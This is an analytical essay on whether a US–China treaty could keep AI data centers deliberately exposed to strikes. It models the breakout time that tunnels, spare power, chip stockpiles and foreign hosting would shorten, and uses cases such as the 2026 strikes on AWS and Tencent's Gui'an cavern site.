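# Preparations That Shorten the Time Needed to Harden AI Compute, and Whether a Treaty Could Limit Them

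## Why states might agree to leave AI data centers exposed

The largest AI models run on clusters of a hundred thousand or more specialized chips, housed in data centers that supply electricity, cooling and network links. A country's AI chips and data centers make up its *AI compute*. Some strategists argue that rival powers, above all the United States and China, would be safer if each left its main AI compute where the other could destroy it. In a *vulnerability agreement*, states would commit to doing this so that none could race toward a decisive lead in AI behind defenses its rivals cannot breach.

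A state could comply with such an agreement and still prepare to withdraw at short notice. It might dig a tunnel and keep it empty, or stockpile chips in a warehouse. These steps have ordinary civilian uses, but they also shorten the time rivals would have to respond if the state withdrew.

### Large, fixed sites

Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College wrote in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that a data center looks like a plain warehouse from outside. An AI data center can be recognized by its power supply. A rack of AI chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack of conventional processors, and some of the larger data centers consume up to 5 million gallons of water a day. American developers are working on an 11-gigawatt campus in Texas and a 7.2-gigawatt campus on 13,000 acres in Montana. A large nuclear reactor produces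 about one gigawatt. Transmission lines and cooling plant on that scale are hard to hide from satellites. They also give an attacker more targets, because cutting off either the power or the water stops the chips.

On March 1, 2026, shortly after the United States and Israel attacked Iran's military and leadership, Iranian drones damaged three data centers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm. Two in the United Arab Emirates were hit directly and one in Bahrain was damaged by a nearby explosion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Two of the UAE region's three "availability zones" went offline, although cloud companies give each zone separate power and networks to keep faults from spreading. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, counted the strikes as the first confirmed military attack on a cloud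 provider of that size. Banking and payment services failed across the region, and Kahn (2026) concluded in *Fortune* that cloud services depend on buildings at fixed addresses, which drones can reach. A month later, another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai, and Iran declared eighteen technology companies legitimate targets.

The damage lasted. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that in September AWS's Bahrain region was in effect out of service, and AWS told customers that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones.

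These strikes are better evidence about buildings than about war between great powers. The outages affected ordinary cloud services, and Iran was firing at small neighbors. In the Modern War Institute article, Vogt and Kollars expect sites inside American or Chinese borders to have some protection from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. But a vulnerability agreement is about those most aggressive attacks, and a power with long-range missiles has far more to fire than Iran's drones.

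### The deterrence argument

The case for exposure comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a government would fear a rival's superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, whether or not the rival could control it. A rival that kept control could develop weapons that cancel other states' nuclear deterrents, and one that lost control would put everyone in danger. Because either outcome threatens a state's survival, they argue, the state will try to disable the rival's project before it succeeds.

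A state that wanted to stop a rival's bid for AI dominance would have many ways to do so. Hendrycks and colleagues list them in order of escalation, starting with espionage, then covert tampering with training runs, open cyberattacks on cooling or power systems, missile strikes on data centers, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Since each government can foresee these responses, neither should expect to complete a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

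Nuclear deterrence works by retaliation, whereas MAIM works by preemption, as *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains in a reply to critics. A state that threatens to retaliate can choose its targets, but a state that means to stop a particular project has to be able to reach that project, so fortification matters more. Physical exposure is only part of this, because hackers and bribed insiders can get at a buried data center too, and the 2025 paper describes missile strikes as probably unnecessary. But missiles are the remaining option if hacking fails, and fortification is meant to protect against them.

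The three authors think that fortification would be unlikely to pay off anyway. Burying a very large data center would add years and great expense, and rivals could sabotage the site before it began operating. They worry more that even a rumor of fortification could cause panic. They cite the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, under which the superpowers stayed vulnerable to each other's missiles, and write, "Formal understandings not to pursue such fortifications help keep the standoff steady."

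The proposal consists of that one sentence, which doesn't say what counts as a fortification, how much compute must stay exposed, or who would check. Hendrycks and colleagues do favor inspections, but to distinguish dangerous AI projects from consumer services. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid hardening "in ways that could be seen as a drastic escalation", and that a rival that hardened anyway would confirm its belligerent intentions. Neither text makes clear whether an empty tunnel would be allowed. This omission is a problem for their own argument, which relies on construction being slow enough for rivals to notice and act. If a state had finished the slow construction years earlier, for some other stated purpose, its rivals would have much less time.

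Critics doubt that the deterrence would work even against an exposed rival. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds no red line that a rival could both state clearly and monitor. AI capability rises gradually, developers cannot predict what the next model will do, and a state can advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Critics also doubt that sabotage would do enough damage. Developers can restart a corrupted training run from an earlier copy, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those within its reach. On this view, sabotage only delays a project, which would do little to deter a state seeking world dominance. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state that halts its program under threat loses about as much as one whose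 program is attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence often works with vague lines (the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response). They add that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race, because it must spend resources on protection that would otherwise go to research.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Oscar Delaney estimates a probability of about 70 percent that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone built superintelligence, 60 percent that China would then delay the American effort by at least six months through sabotage or force, and 60 percent that the United States would then back down. Multiplied together, these give roughly a one in four chance that MAIM describes what will happen. The figures are one analyst's judgment. One reason to doubt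 the last step is that the United States might instead carry on in hardened underground data centers or spread its training over many sites. Delaney lists early hardening and investment in distributed training as sensible policy for anyone who would rather see America race, and a vulnerability agreement would have to limit both.

No states have agreed to leave their AI data centers exposed. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) set five goals for the autumn's US-China talks, and such an agreement was not among them. The September summit in Washington produced a channel for AI-related incidents and plans for a November dialogue on AI (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In Shenzhen in November, the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but Udinmwen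 noted that neither side explained how (2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

### Hardening, dispersal and breakout time

A state could protect its compute by hardening or dispersing it. *Hardening* means shielding compute from physical attack, chiefly by putting it under rock or reinforced concrete. *Dispersal* means spreading it over many sites, at home or abroad, so that no small set of strikes can disable it. Amazon's zones in Bahrain were a modest form of dispersal, but the damage spanned several zones and exceeded what the company had designed its multi-zone services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Against an enemy with many weapons, a state needs many sites that are far apart. Sites in other countries add a political obstacle, because the attacker would have to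 bomb a third party.

Compute that complies with a vulnerability agreement is in the *exposed posture*. *Breakout time* is the time from a decision to leave that posture until a stated amount of compute is running in hardened or dispersed sites. The decision may be secret, so a rival may have less warning than the breakout time suggests. Processors that have been moved into a tunnel but lack power or cooling do not count toward the stated amount.

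The term "breakout time" comes from nuclear policy, where the measure is simpler. *Iran's Nuclear Hedging Strategy* (Eisenstadt 2023) defines it in its glossary as the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb at its declared facilities. Turning that material into a weapon takes additional time. AI compute has no natural unit like one bomb's worth of uranium, because no particular number of chips separates a harmless cluster from a decisive one. Negotiators would therefore have to choose the amount of compute that counts as breakout.

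Eisenstadt also distinguishes routes out of a treaty, and they apply fairly well to compute. In an *overt breakout*, a state uses its declared facilities in open violation of the treaty or after withdrawing from it. With compute, the state would announce its withdrawal and start moving chips underground. In a *sneak-out*, it works at an undeclared site, which here would mean equipping a secret cavern. In a *creep-out*, it slowly increases permitted activity until the last step is short. It would do this by adding protected capacity a little at a time under whatever exceptions the agreement allows.

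### Hedging and latency

For two decades, scholars have studied states that could build nuclear weapons but have not. In *Never Say Never Again* (2002–03), Ariel Levite asked why the dozens of nuclear powers forecast in the 1960s never appeared. He attributed this partly to "nuclear hedging", a strategy between pursuing nuclear weapons and giving them up, in which a state keeps a workable option to build them.

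*Latency* refers only to capability. Scott Sagan, in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, framed it as how quickly a government could build a weapon if it chose to. Joseph Pilat, in *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, the report of a 2014 workshop, traced it to the dual-use nature of nuclear technology, since the plants and skills that serve a power program also serve a weapons program. Eisenstadt defines hedging as latency plus intent.

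Outsiders cannot see a state's intent. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, count 32 states that have at some time been able to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium, which the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid. Ten of them are or were nuclear powers, 17 others had a weapons program at some point, and five never had one. In Whitlark and Mehta's statistical analysis, latency is associated with rivalries, alliances and economic capacity, and there is little sign that energy needs drive it, whatever governments say. The proportions among these 32 states should not be applied to tunnels and generators, which almost every country builds for ordinary reasons, but intent is hard to judge there too. Japan and Iran have both had enrichment or reprocessing technology, and an inspector could not tell from a list of their equipment which of them had recently wanted a bomb.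 Levite (2019) urged researchers to consider alternative explanations for the nuclear activity they observe and to obtain good primary data, which is seldom available in a live dispute.

Christopher Ford, a former US nonproliferation official, is more pessimistic about treaties. In *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents* (2024), he describes latency as a continuum and as the default condition of any reasonably advanced country. Germany's share in a uranium-enrichment consortium causes none of the widespread worry that Iran's program does. If the threat a capability poses depends on context, a general rule will restrict harmless states or miss dangerous ones, and Ford would rather rely on deterrence and pressure. This is a serious objection to any list of forbidden preparations, but it has less force between two parties that have agreed to stay exposed, since both have already accepted that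 each has a legitimate interest in the other's preparations.

For AI compute, a *hedging preparation* is a step that shortens breakout time without itself being a breakout, whatever its purpose. Despite the name, this is closer to latency than to hedging in Eisenstadt's sense, which involves intent. The definition leaves intent out because an inspector can measure a tunnel but not a government's reasons for digging it.

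### Four preparations and their ordinary uses

The first is ready-made underground space. A mining company that has finished extracting a seam of limestone is left with a dry cavern, which it may rent out for storage. Even a state that plans to put computers underground may want to protect them from hostile neighbors rather than a rival superpower. The UAE began to consider underground data centers after the Iranian strikes, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

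Spare power and cooling capacity is even more common. Data centers typically have industrial-scale backup generators to keep them running through blackouts. Generators beside a suitable tunnel could also power chips installed there later.

Chips in storage may only be spares, because processors fail and an operator with a hundred thousand of them wants replacements on hand. But a large enough stockpile could also equip a hardened site without new orders from a manufacturer.

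Of the four preparations, agreements to host compute abroad have the most clearly demonstrated value. AWS customers who kept their data only in Bahrain lost it, so a bank that now reserves standby capacity on another continent is being prudent. A government with the same contract would have somewhere to move its AI models as soon as it decided to disperse them.

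## Calculating breakout time and what each preparation saves

How much time an empty tunnel or a hosting agreement saves depends on what else the state has prepared. An empty tunnel saves no time if the state could dig a new one before its electricity supply was ready. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, asks how states could lengthen breakout times and leaves the question open. Part of the answer lies in how the length of a project depends on which steps must wait for others. Construction planners calculate this for every large job, using only addition and comparison.

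### One route to protection

To put compute underground, a state needs a tunnel and a power supply, and separate crews can work on the two at once. Neither is any use without the other, so the slower one decides when the next step can begin. Cooling equipment and racks go in after that, and the chips come last. The time for this route is the longest of the inputs obtained in parallel, plus the finishing steps:

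*time for the underground route = max(tunnel, power) + cooling and racks + moving chips*

A real project has more inputs, such as transformers and fiber-optic links. An input goes inside the brackets if the state can obtain it during the digging, and outside if it has to wait until the digging is done. The *critical path* is the chain of dependent steps that determines the finishing date. A *long-lead item* is an input that takes so long to build or obtain that it sets the pace of the whole project.

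Here is an example in which every duration is assumed. A state decides to move a certain amount of compute under rock. Digging takes 30 months and the power supply takes 36, but the two proceed at the same time, so together they take 36 months. Installing cooling and racks then takes 9 months, and moving the chips from their exposed data centers takes another 3. The total is 36 + 9 + 3 = 48 months.

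If the state had a tunnel ready before it decided, it would still wait 36 months for power, so the total would still be 48 months. If it had the power supply ready instead, it would wait 30 months for the tunnel and finish in 42. If it had both, only the 12 months of finishing steps would remain.

The tunnel alone saves no time, the power supply alone saves 6 months, and the two together save 36 months. A negotiator who assessed each preparation separately might reasonably allow both. But the time each one saves depends on the order in which the state acquires them, and a tunnel saves 30 months for a state that already has the power supply.

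Finishing steps, by contrast, come one after another at the end, so each month saved on them shortens the total by a month, whatever else the state has done. If the state stored prefabricated cooling units and cut the cooling step from 9 months to 4, it would finish 5 months sooner in each of the four cases. That would be a modest gain for a state with nothing else ready, but it would take a state with a tunnel and power from 12 months to 7.

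Because preparations for one route make each other more valuable, an agreement doesn't have to stop all of them. A reliable limit on advance power supply would keep the underground route at 48 months however many tunnels the state dug, and a reliable limit on tunnels would keep it at 42 months however many generators the state bought. Either limit would preserve most of the warning time, but that warning would then depend heavily on a single limit. A state that already had the power supply and secretly finished a tunnel would cut its time from 42 months to 12. A partial violation would save proportionately less time, so if the state had secretly done 10 of the 30 months of digging, it would still need 32 months.

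### Several routes

A state that disperses its compute abroad needs no tunnel. Assume that moving the same amount of compute to host countries takes 24 months from a standing start, and 6 if the state has agreed terms and reserved space beforehand. The state will take whichever route is quicker, so across alternative routes the shortest time counts:

*breakout time = min(underground route, hosting route)*

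This also shortens the breakout time of a state with no preparations, to 24 months, because hosting takes half as long as going underground.

| Domestic preparations | Underground route | Breakout time, hosting not agreed | Breakout time, hosting agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 months | 24 months | 6 months |
| Tunnel | 48 months | 24 months | 6 months |
| Power | 42 months | 24 months | 6 months |
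| Tunnel and power | 12 months | 12 months | 6 months |

A treaty would need to limit each breakout route separately, because a side could use any route left unregulated. If the two sides banned every spare tunnel and generator, a side with a hosting agreement abroad could still break out in 6 months. If they banned hosting agreements but not domestic preparations, a side could break out in 12 months.

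As long as unprepared hosting takes 24 months, making the underground route take longer than that adds no warning time. The finishing steps take 12 months, so an agreement could let a state have its power supply ready and come within 12 months of completing its tunnel without reducing warning time. Stricter domestic rules would add warning time only if something also slowed hosting.

The formula covers only the routes its users include. Spreading compute over many small domestic sites, such as disused factories, is a third route, with its own inputs and its own completion time. A government that carefully surveyed tunnels and foreign contracts but overlooked these sites could badly misjudge its rival's breakout time.

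Uncertainty about durations also changes the average breakout time, lengthening it when several steps must all finish and shortening it when any one of several routes is enough. Suppose that a state needs both a tunnel and a power supply before it can move on, and that each is equally likely to take 24 or 36 months, independently of the other. Each takes 30 months on average, but both are ready at 24 months only one time in four, so the state waits 33 months on average. If the state instead starts two complete routes, each equally likely to take 24 or 36 months and again independent, the quicker one takes 27 months on average. A state that can try several routes at once will tend to finish sooner than the estimate for any single one, so a rival who wants to be safe should calculate with the low end of each range.

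### How much longer underground construction takes

A 2025 estimate is that underground construction takes three to five times as long as a standard build. If that were right, a rival could estimate how long an underground data center would take by multiplying the construction time of an ordinary one.

Published support for the figure is thin. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat to go underground easily, and Delaney expects that defending compute would take a lot of time, effort and money. Both points are plausible, but neither includes an estimate of how long the work would take. Finished projects provide little data on construction time, because underground data centers are still a specialized niche, according to Miller (2026) in *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers*. Miller also calls them expensive, but a government that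 thinks its survival is at stake may pay to build faster, so their cost doesn't reliably indicate how long they would take to build.

The estimate also depends on the baseline build time to which the multiplier is applied. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites two figures from the research group Epoch AI. The fastest planned build for a gigawatt-scale frontier data center is 12 months, and the fastest completed buildout of a frontier facility took about 4. Multiplying by three to five gives 36 to 60 months for the first figure and 12 to 20 for the second. The 48 months in the worked example is in the middle of the first range and far outside the second. An estimate that runs from one year to five would be of little use to a rival planning its response.

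A single multiplier has a more basic problem, which better data on finished bunkers wouldn't fix. It treats the underground site as a slower version of the surface site, but the extra time comes from particular inputs. In the worked example, a surface data center that also needed 36 months for power would take the same 48 months, provided its building was finished while it waited for power. Going underground would add no time, so the multiplier would be one. If power took only 6 months, the surface site could be running in 18 months (again assuming the building kept pace), while the underground site would need 42 because of the digging, making the multiplier 2.3. A state with an empty tunnel wouldn't need to dig, so an estimate based on new excavation would overstate its breakout time, perhaps by years.

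Treaty inspectors would therefore do better to estimate each input for the actual site and put those estimates into the formula than to use the three-to-five figure.

### Why the amount of compute matters

Breakout time runs until a stated amount of compute is protected, and a smaller amount usually takes less time. Suppose that for a tenth of the compute in the example, the tunnel takes 15 months and power takes 12. Even if the finishing steps took as long as before, the state would have that tenth under rock after 27 months instead of 48. It could also protect the full amount sooner by putting some chips abroad and some underground than by using either route alone. The parties would therefore need to know how long it takes to protect various amounts, and then decide which amount matters.

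That depends on what a rival could achieve by destroying the rest. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney object to the deterrence argument on the grounds that a state can rebuild a destroyed data center or move its training elsewhere. A 2026 model of strikes on American and Chinese compute quantifies this objection.

The model starts with the "effective compute" needed to train an AI of a given level, up to superintelligence. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips, so an algorithm that does the same job with half the computation doubles a country's effective compute. The model projects each country's compute from a forecast of worldwide growth and Epoch AI's data on existing clusters. China starts with about 14 percent of the world total, which falls to 9 percent by the date of the strike as it loses smuggling and other sources of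 chips. A strike removes part of a country's compute and slows its progress in algorithms, because researchers have fewer chips for experiments. The delay is the extra time the country then needs to reach the target.

In the lightest scenarios, the attacker hits either the largest data centers or the supply chain. Destroying between half and 90 percent of existing compute in a single wave causes little delay, because each year's new chips add more compute than the previous year's and soon replace the loss. Hitting the few factories that make and package advanced chips produces a peak delay nearly ten times as long. Hitting the factories works best before anyone has evidence of very powerful AI, because by the time there is evidence, the defender has already installed most of the chips it needs.

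In the medium scenario, the attacker strikes both kinds of target. The peak delay is not much greater, but the strikes stay effective for longer. In the heaviest scenario, the attacker destroys 90 percent of existing compute and then 90 percent of whatever the defender adds each month. Only this sustained campaign greatly restricts the defender's compute.

The estimated delay is roughly one to five years. No scenario produced a delay of more than three years for attacks in the last year before superintelligence. The defender can recover much of the lost time by reallocating the surviving compute. If the government gives the leading developer 90 percent of it and all of that share goes to AI research, the effect of a medium strike nearly disappears. After a light strike, the leading developer could end up with more compute than it would have had without the attack.

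These forecasts are built on other forecasts and depend heavily on assumptions about growth in chips and algorithms. The author assumes that the defender keeps to its original construction schedule after being bombed, with the government paying if investors withdraw. This assumption favors the defender, but the model also makes strikes look easier than they would be, because it measures them by the share of compute destroyed. The author expects an attacker to need to hit several dozen targets, and a single data center may have several halls and grid connections to hit separately. The model also leaves out attacks on anything except compute and its supply chain. It has no variable for hardened sites, so a negotiator can't read the value of a tunnel directly from its results.

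Preparations can help indirectly by protecting some compute, because losses slow research more as they approach 100 percent. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models AI development on the assumption that the pace of research at a given level of AI rises with the square root of the compute used for it, so four times the compute doubles the pace. This is a common kind of assumption about diminishing returns. Under it, a state that lost 90 percent of its research compute would still work at roughly 32 percent of its former pace, but one that lost 98 percent would work at roughly 14 percent. Protecting a tenth of the compute would prevent an attacker from causing the larger loss.

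Reallocating compute lowers the threshold further. Suppose the leading developer does its research on a fifth of the country's compute, and the rest serves customers and other firms. If the state protected a fifth of the total and gave it all to that developer, the research could continue at full pace after a strike destroyed everything else. The breakout threshold should therefore be based on how much compute the leading project uses, and a share of national capacity that looks modest may be enough for breakout.

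The amount of compute treated as dangerous also can't stay fixed for the life of a treaty, because the same chips can train a stronger AI as algorithms improve. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that once AI systems can automate AI research, breakout times may be very short even with limited compute. A threshold of, say, 50,000 chips that was low enough in the first year could be dangerous by the fifth, and the breakout time for a dangerous amount would have fallen even if neither side had dug or bought anything.

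The strike model also implies an upper limit on the value of a vulnerability agreement. If strikes on fully exposed compute delay a determined state by only a few years, then a state that breaks out deprives its rival only of the ability to impose that delay, because the rival could never have stopped it permanently.

### Time to notice and respond

Whether a breakout time is long enough depends on how quickly a rival can detect the breakout, confirm the evidence, decide what to do and act before the compute is protected. If detection takes 10 months and the response takes 4, the rival has 10 months to spare against a breakout time of 24 months but is 2 months too late against one of 12. Preparation also makes detection harder, because a state that already has a tunnel and power has mostly indoor work left to do. Gan applies the same test to an agreed pause in AI development, where the leader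 has to detect a secret advance and restart before the follower catches up. In Gan's illustrative figures, the follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two, because both countries keep adding chips. An inspection system that needs 10 months would therefore be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later. Hardening is a different problem, but breakout times could shrink in a similar way as builders get faster and chips more powerful. The response is easier to shorten than the detection. An article in War on the Rocks on verifying AI agreements proposes that the parties settle in advance what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it, which would save weeks or months of argument.

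A notice period for withdrawal can add to the warning. Finke recommends 4 months for an agreement that limits AI training, reasoning that signatories need time to stay ahead of an outsider that has obtained chips and begun to build. That is fairly short. Of 86 international agreements that other researchers had examined, about 28 percent had shorter periods. In a vulnerability agreement, a state with hosting arranged abroad would give 4 months' notice and then need 6 more to move. Its rivals would have 10 months, but only if the state announced its withdrawal and waited for the notice to expire before moving any chips.

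## Judging tunnels and other ready-made underground space

In the worked example, a finished tunnel saved up to 30 months of digging, assuming that chips could be installed immediately. That would not be possible in many tunnels. An underground data hall needs good rock overhead, a large floor, more than one entrance, and routes for air, cooling, power and network cables. Old mines and bunkers often have suitable rock and floor space, but they rarely have enough cooling or power for AI chips.

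### What a data hall needs besides a hole

The rock above a tunnel has to be thicker than a bomb can penetrate. The heaviest American bunker-busting bomb, the 30,000-pound GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator, can reportedly penetrate 60 meters into the ground before it explodes, according to *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Fordow, an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant that American bombers attacked in June 2025, was reportedly at least 80 meters underground. Bombs penetrate less deeply into hard rock than into soft rock, so the necessary depth varies by site. Pickaxe Mountain, where Iran has been tunneling since 2020, is part of an old volcanic arc of tough rock, according to Scientific American's *Ancient geology could insulate Iran’s nuclear centrifuges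 from bombing*.

Bad rock can also force builders to abandon a tunnel. At a new site north of Isfahan, Iranian crews started tunnels on the western side of a mountain, gave up after a few months and went in elsewhere. In *A New UGF Near Isfahan*, Lair (2026) noticed that the spoil (the rock that crews dig out and dump) was red at the abandoned entrances and grey and gold at the others, which suggests that the ground at the abandoned entrances was unfavorable. At Pickaxe, water runs steadily from one of the four tunnel entrances, and Iran left that entrance until last, according to Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso in *Update on Iran’s Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, published by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington nonprofit that tracks Iran's nuclear program. A state with a finished tunnel no longer faces such surprises, so it can predict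 its breakout time better than a state that has yet to dig.

An attacker may be able to disable an underground hall by striking only its entrances. In June 2025 the United States fired cruise missiles at the tunnel entrances of Isfahan's underground complex, and CSIS thinks the Pentagon might prefer the same method at Pickaxe. Iran has adapted its entrances. Those at Pickaxe have a U-shaped bend, which could stop a missile from flying straight in and would weaken the shock wave from an explosion outside. At Isfahan, Iran has built walls up to 4 meters thick in front of one entrance, and vehicles must now follow a curved path around them. A data center with a single entrance would be vulnerable even under deep rock, since one strike could cut it off from its staff and spare parts.

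Ventilation is harder to protect. Fordow was too deep for the bombs to reach, so the US Air Force dropped twelve of them on its ventilation shafts, which carried the blast down toward the centrifuges. According to *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, Iran would have to rebuild or repair the ventilation before it could run the plant again.

AI chips make this problem worse because they turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Air or water has to carry the heat out of the mountain through large shafts or pipes, and equipment outside has to release it. Iran's behavior at Natanz, its largest known enrichment site, suggests how much such equipment matters in wartime. After the 2025 attacks, Iran scattered at least 19 chillers around the complex, probably to save them from another strike, because they are hard to replace. Because the cooling equipment is outside, rock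 protects a state's chips better than its ability to use them. An attacker who destroyed a buried data center's coolers would stop the computing but leave the chips intact, and a state with spare coolers could start again.

### What mines and bunkers supply

Miller notes that most underground data centers occupy existing caves, mines or military shelters. In Stockholm, the internet provider Bahnhof runs its Pionen data center in a civil-defense bunker from 1943. It is about 30 meters down, half the depth the GBU-57 bomb can reportedly reach. In Boyers, Pennsylvania, the storage company Iron Mountain uses a limestone mine that closed in the early 1950s. The air there stays between 53 and 55 °F, which is ideal for storing old film and documents. The cool air would do little for AI chips, because they would soon warm the surrounding rock and their heat would then have to be moved outside.

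The table gives the usual case for each kind of space. Individual sites vary a lot.

| Need | Purpose-dug empty tunnel | Disused mine | Old bunker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock overhead | As deep as the builder chose | As deep as the mineral lay | Enough for the weapons of its day |
| Floor area | As large as the builder chose | Often very large | Usually small |
| Entrances | Several, if planned | Wide and unprotected | Few but protected |
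| Ventilation | Enough for construction crews | Enough for miners and machinery | Enough for occupants |
| Cooling for AI chips | None | None | None |
| Power and network cables | A construction supply | Whatever the mine left behind | Enough for the original use |

A deep mine with a sound roof could remove most of the digging, but the state would still have to strengthen the roof, drain the floor and add protected shafts. A bunker has room for only a small amount of compute, though that may be enough if the leading project needs only a small share of national capacity. None of the three spaces shortens the wait for power, which in the worked example took longer than building the tunnel.

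### Tencent's tunnels at Gui'an

The best-known data center under a hill in China belongs to Tencent, the company behind WeChat, and is in Gui'an, a development zone in the southwestern province of Guizhou. Tencent announced it in 2018 through an April Fool's joke, and Data Center Dynamics then worked out from Chinese state television what the company was building. On a 51-hectare site, Tencent had opened up more than 30,000 square meters of tunnels in a hill 100 meters high, partly by enlarging natural caves. Deng, in *Tencent builds giant bomb shelter in remote Chinese province Guizhou*, describes five entrances on one side of the hill, each about 15 meters high and divided into two floors.

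By 2023 the site was complete enough that Xinhua's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023) presented it as China's first cavern data center. It has room for 300,000 servers, 50,000 in the tunnels and the rest in ordinary buildings.

Tencent says the site is meant to keep its most important data safe, and its founder, Ma Huateng, called the project "the safest data center in China". The company also wanted cheap cooling, and expected outside air to provide it for 70 percent of the year. Inspectors from China's industry ministry found that the site used about 10 percent more electricity than its computers alone, compared with 73 percent more at a typical new Chinese data center. Guizhou also offers tax breaks and discounted electricity, so there are good commercial reasons to build there.

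The tunnels offer real protection, but how much is hard to judge. Tencent reportedly designed them to the highest civil air-defense standard, with heavy metal gates at the entrances. A 15-meter-high hall at the foot of a 100-meter hill has at most 85 meters of rock above it, and less toward the slopes. That is close to the estimates for Fordow, but a hill with natural caves may have weak places that solid granite would not. A civil-defense rating is also weak evidence that the cooling would survive an attack aimed at it.

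For a vulnerability agreement, a working site like this one matters more than an empty tunnel. It already has power, cooling, cables and staff, so its owner could begin a breakout by replacing ordinary servers with AI chips. A rule that covered only unused tunnels would not apply to such a site.

### How many AI chips would fit

Floor area gives an upper limit. The American company Torus sells a prefabricated unit that holds 576 of Nvidia's B300 chips, draws 1.2 megawatts and occupies 577 square feet, or about 54 square meters, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Torus Foundry Sells 12-Week Inference Blocks on Grid Capacity That Already Exists* (2026). Assume that such units could fill a third of Tencent's 30,000 square meters, with the rest left for aisles, pumps and electrical equipment:

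*10,000 m² ÷ 54 m² per unit ≈ 185 units ≈ 107,000 chips, drawing 222 megawatts*

At 100 kilowatts a rack, that is roughly 2,200 racks. The tunnels therefore have enough floor area for one of the 100,000-chip clusters that train the largest AI models.

The cooling supports far fewer chips than the floor area does. Tencent built it for 50,000 ordinary servers. Assuming each server draws 500 watts, the tunnels can remove about 25 megawatts of heat. At 1.2 megawatts a unit, that is enough for 21 units, or about 12,000 chips, which would take up 4 percent of the floor. If the servers draw 300 watts, the limit is about 7,000 chips. If they draw a kilowatt, it is about 24,000, which is still well below the floor-area limit.

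Stronger fans would not close the gap. A cubic meter of air that warms by 15 °C carries away about 18 kilojoules, so removing 222 megawatts takes some 12,300 cubic meters of air a second. If the five entrances are as wide as they are high, and half of the opening is used for intake and half for exhaust, the air would have to move through them at about 22 meters a second, the speed of a strong gale. The present 25 megawatts requires only 2.5 meters a second, a light breeze.

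Water carries much more heat than the same volume of air. About 5 cubic meters of water a second, warming by 10 °C, could remove the full 222 megawatts, and a pipe less than two meters across could carry that flow. The state would then need a large bank of coolers outside the hill, where satellites could see them and missiles could hit them. Someone checking the site from outside should therefore look first at the power lines and cooling equipment, and treat the floor area as an upper limit on what the state could add later.

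### New plans to bury data centers

The largest plan is in the United Arab Emirates, whose government began reviewing its AI projects soon after Iran's attacks in March 2026. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, September 11, 2026) cites six people familiar with the matter. The original design was a single 5-gigawatt campus covering 10 square miles of Abu Dhabi. Four of the six said the project will now probably become a network of data centers across the country, with air defenses and some underground construction. Officials are also considering putting the facilities with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Most of the UAE is flat desert, but it has mountain ranges in the north and northeast.

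The plan is not final. Reuters could not find out how close officials were to a decision, or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was going ahead as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details. The project's first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, will apparently stay where it is, with some added protection. Dubai's new airport may also go partly underground (Warner, 2026, *UAE infrastructure moves underground*).

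Even after recently coming under missile fire, the UAE is thinking of burying only part of its AI capacity. That fits Hendrycks and Khoja's doubts about burying frontier data centers. But the same redesign would both harden and disperse the UAE's compute, and the attacks give the country a clearly genuine reason for doing so.

Money would probably not stop a richer state from doing the same. Stargate UAE is to cost $30 billion for a gigawatt, so at the same price the 222 megawatts in the Gui'an estimate would cost about $6.7 billion. If Tencent's 30,000 square meters counts both floors, its crews had to clear about 225,000 cubic meters, minus whatever space the natural caves already provided. At $1,000 a cubic meter, a deliberately high guess, the excavation would cost $225 million, or about 3 percent of the price of the computing. Blast doors and protected shafts would add to that. Miller's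 verdict that bunkers are expensive may well hold for a company storing ordinary data, but excavation is a small part of the cost of a site filled with AI chips, so a ready-made tunnel mainly saves time.

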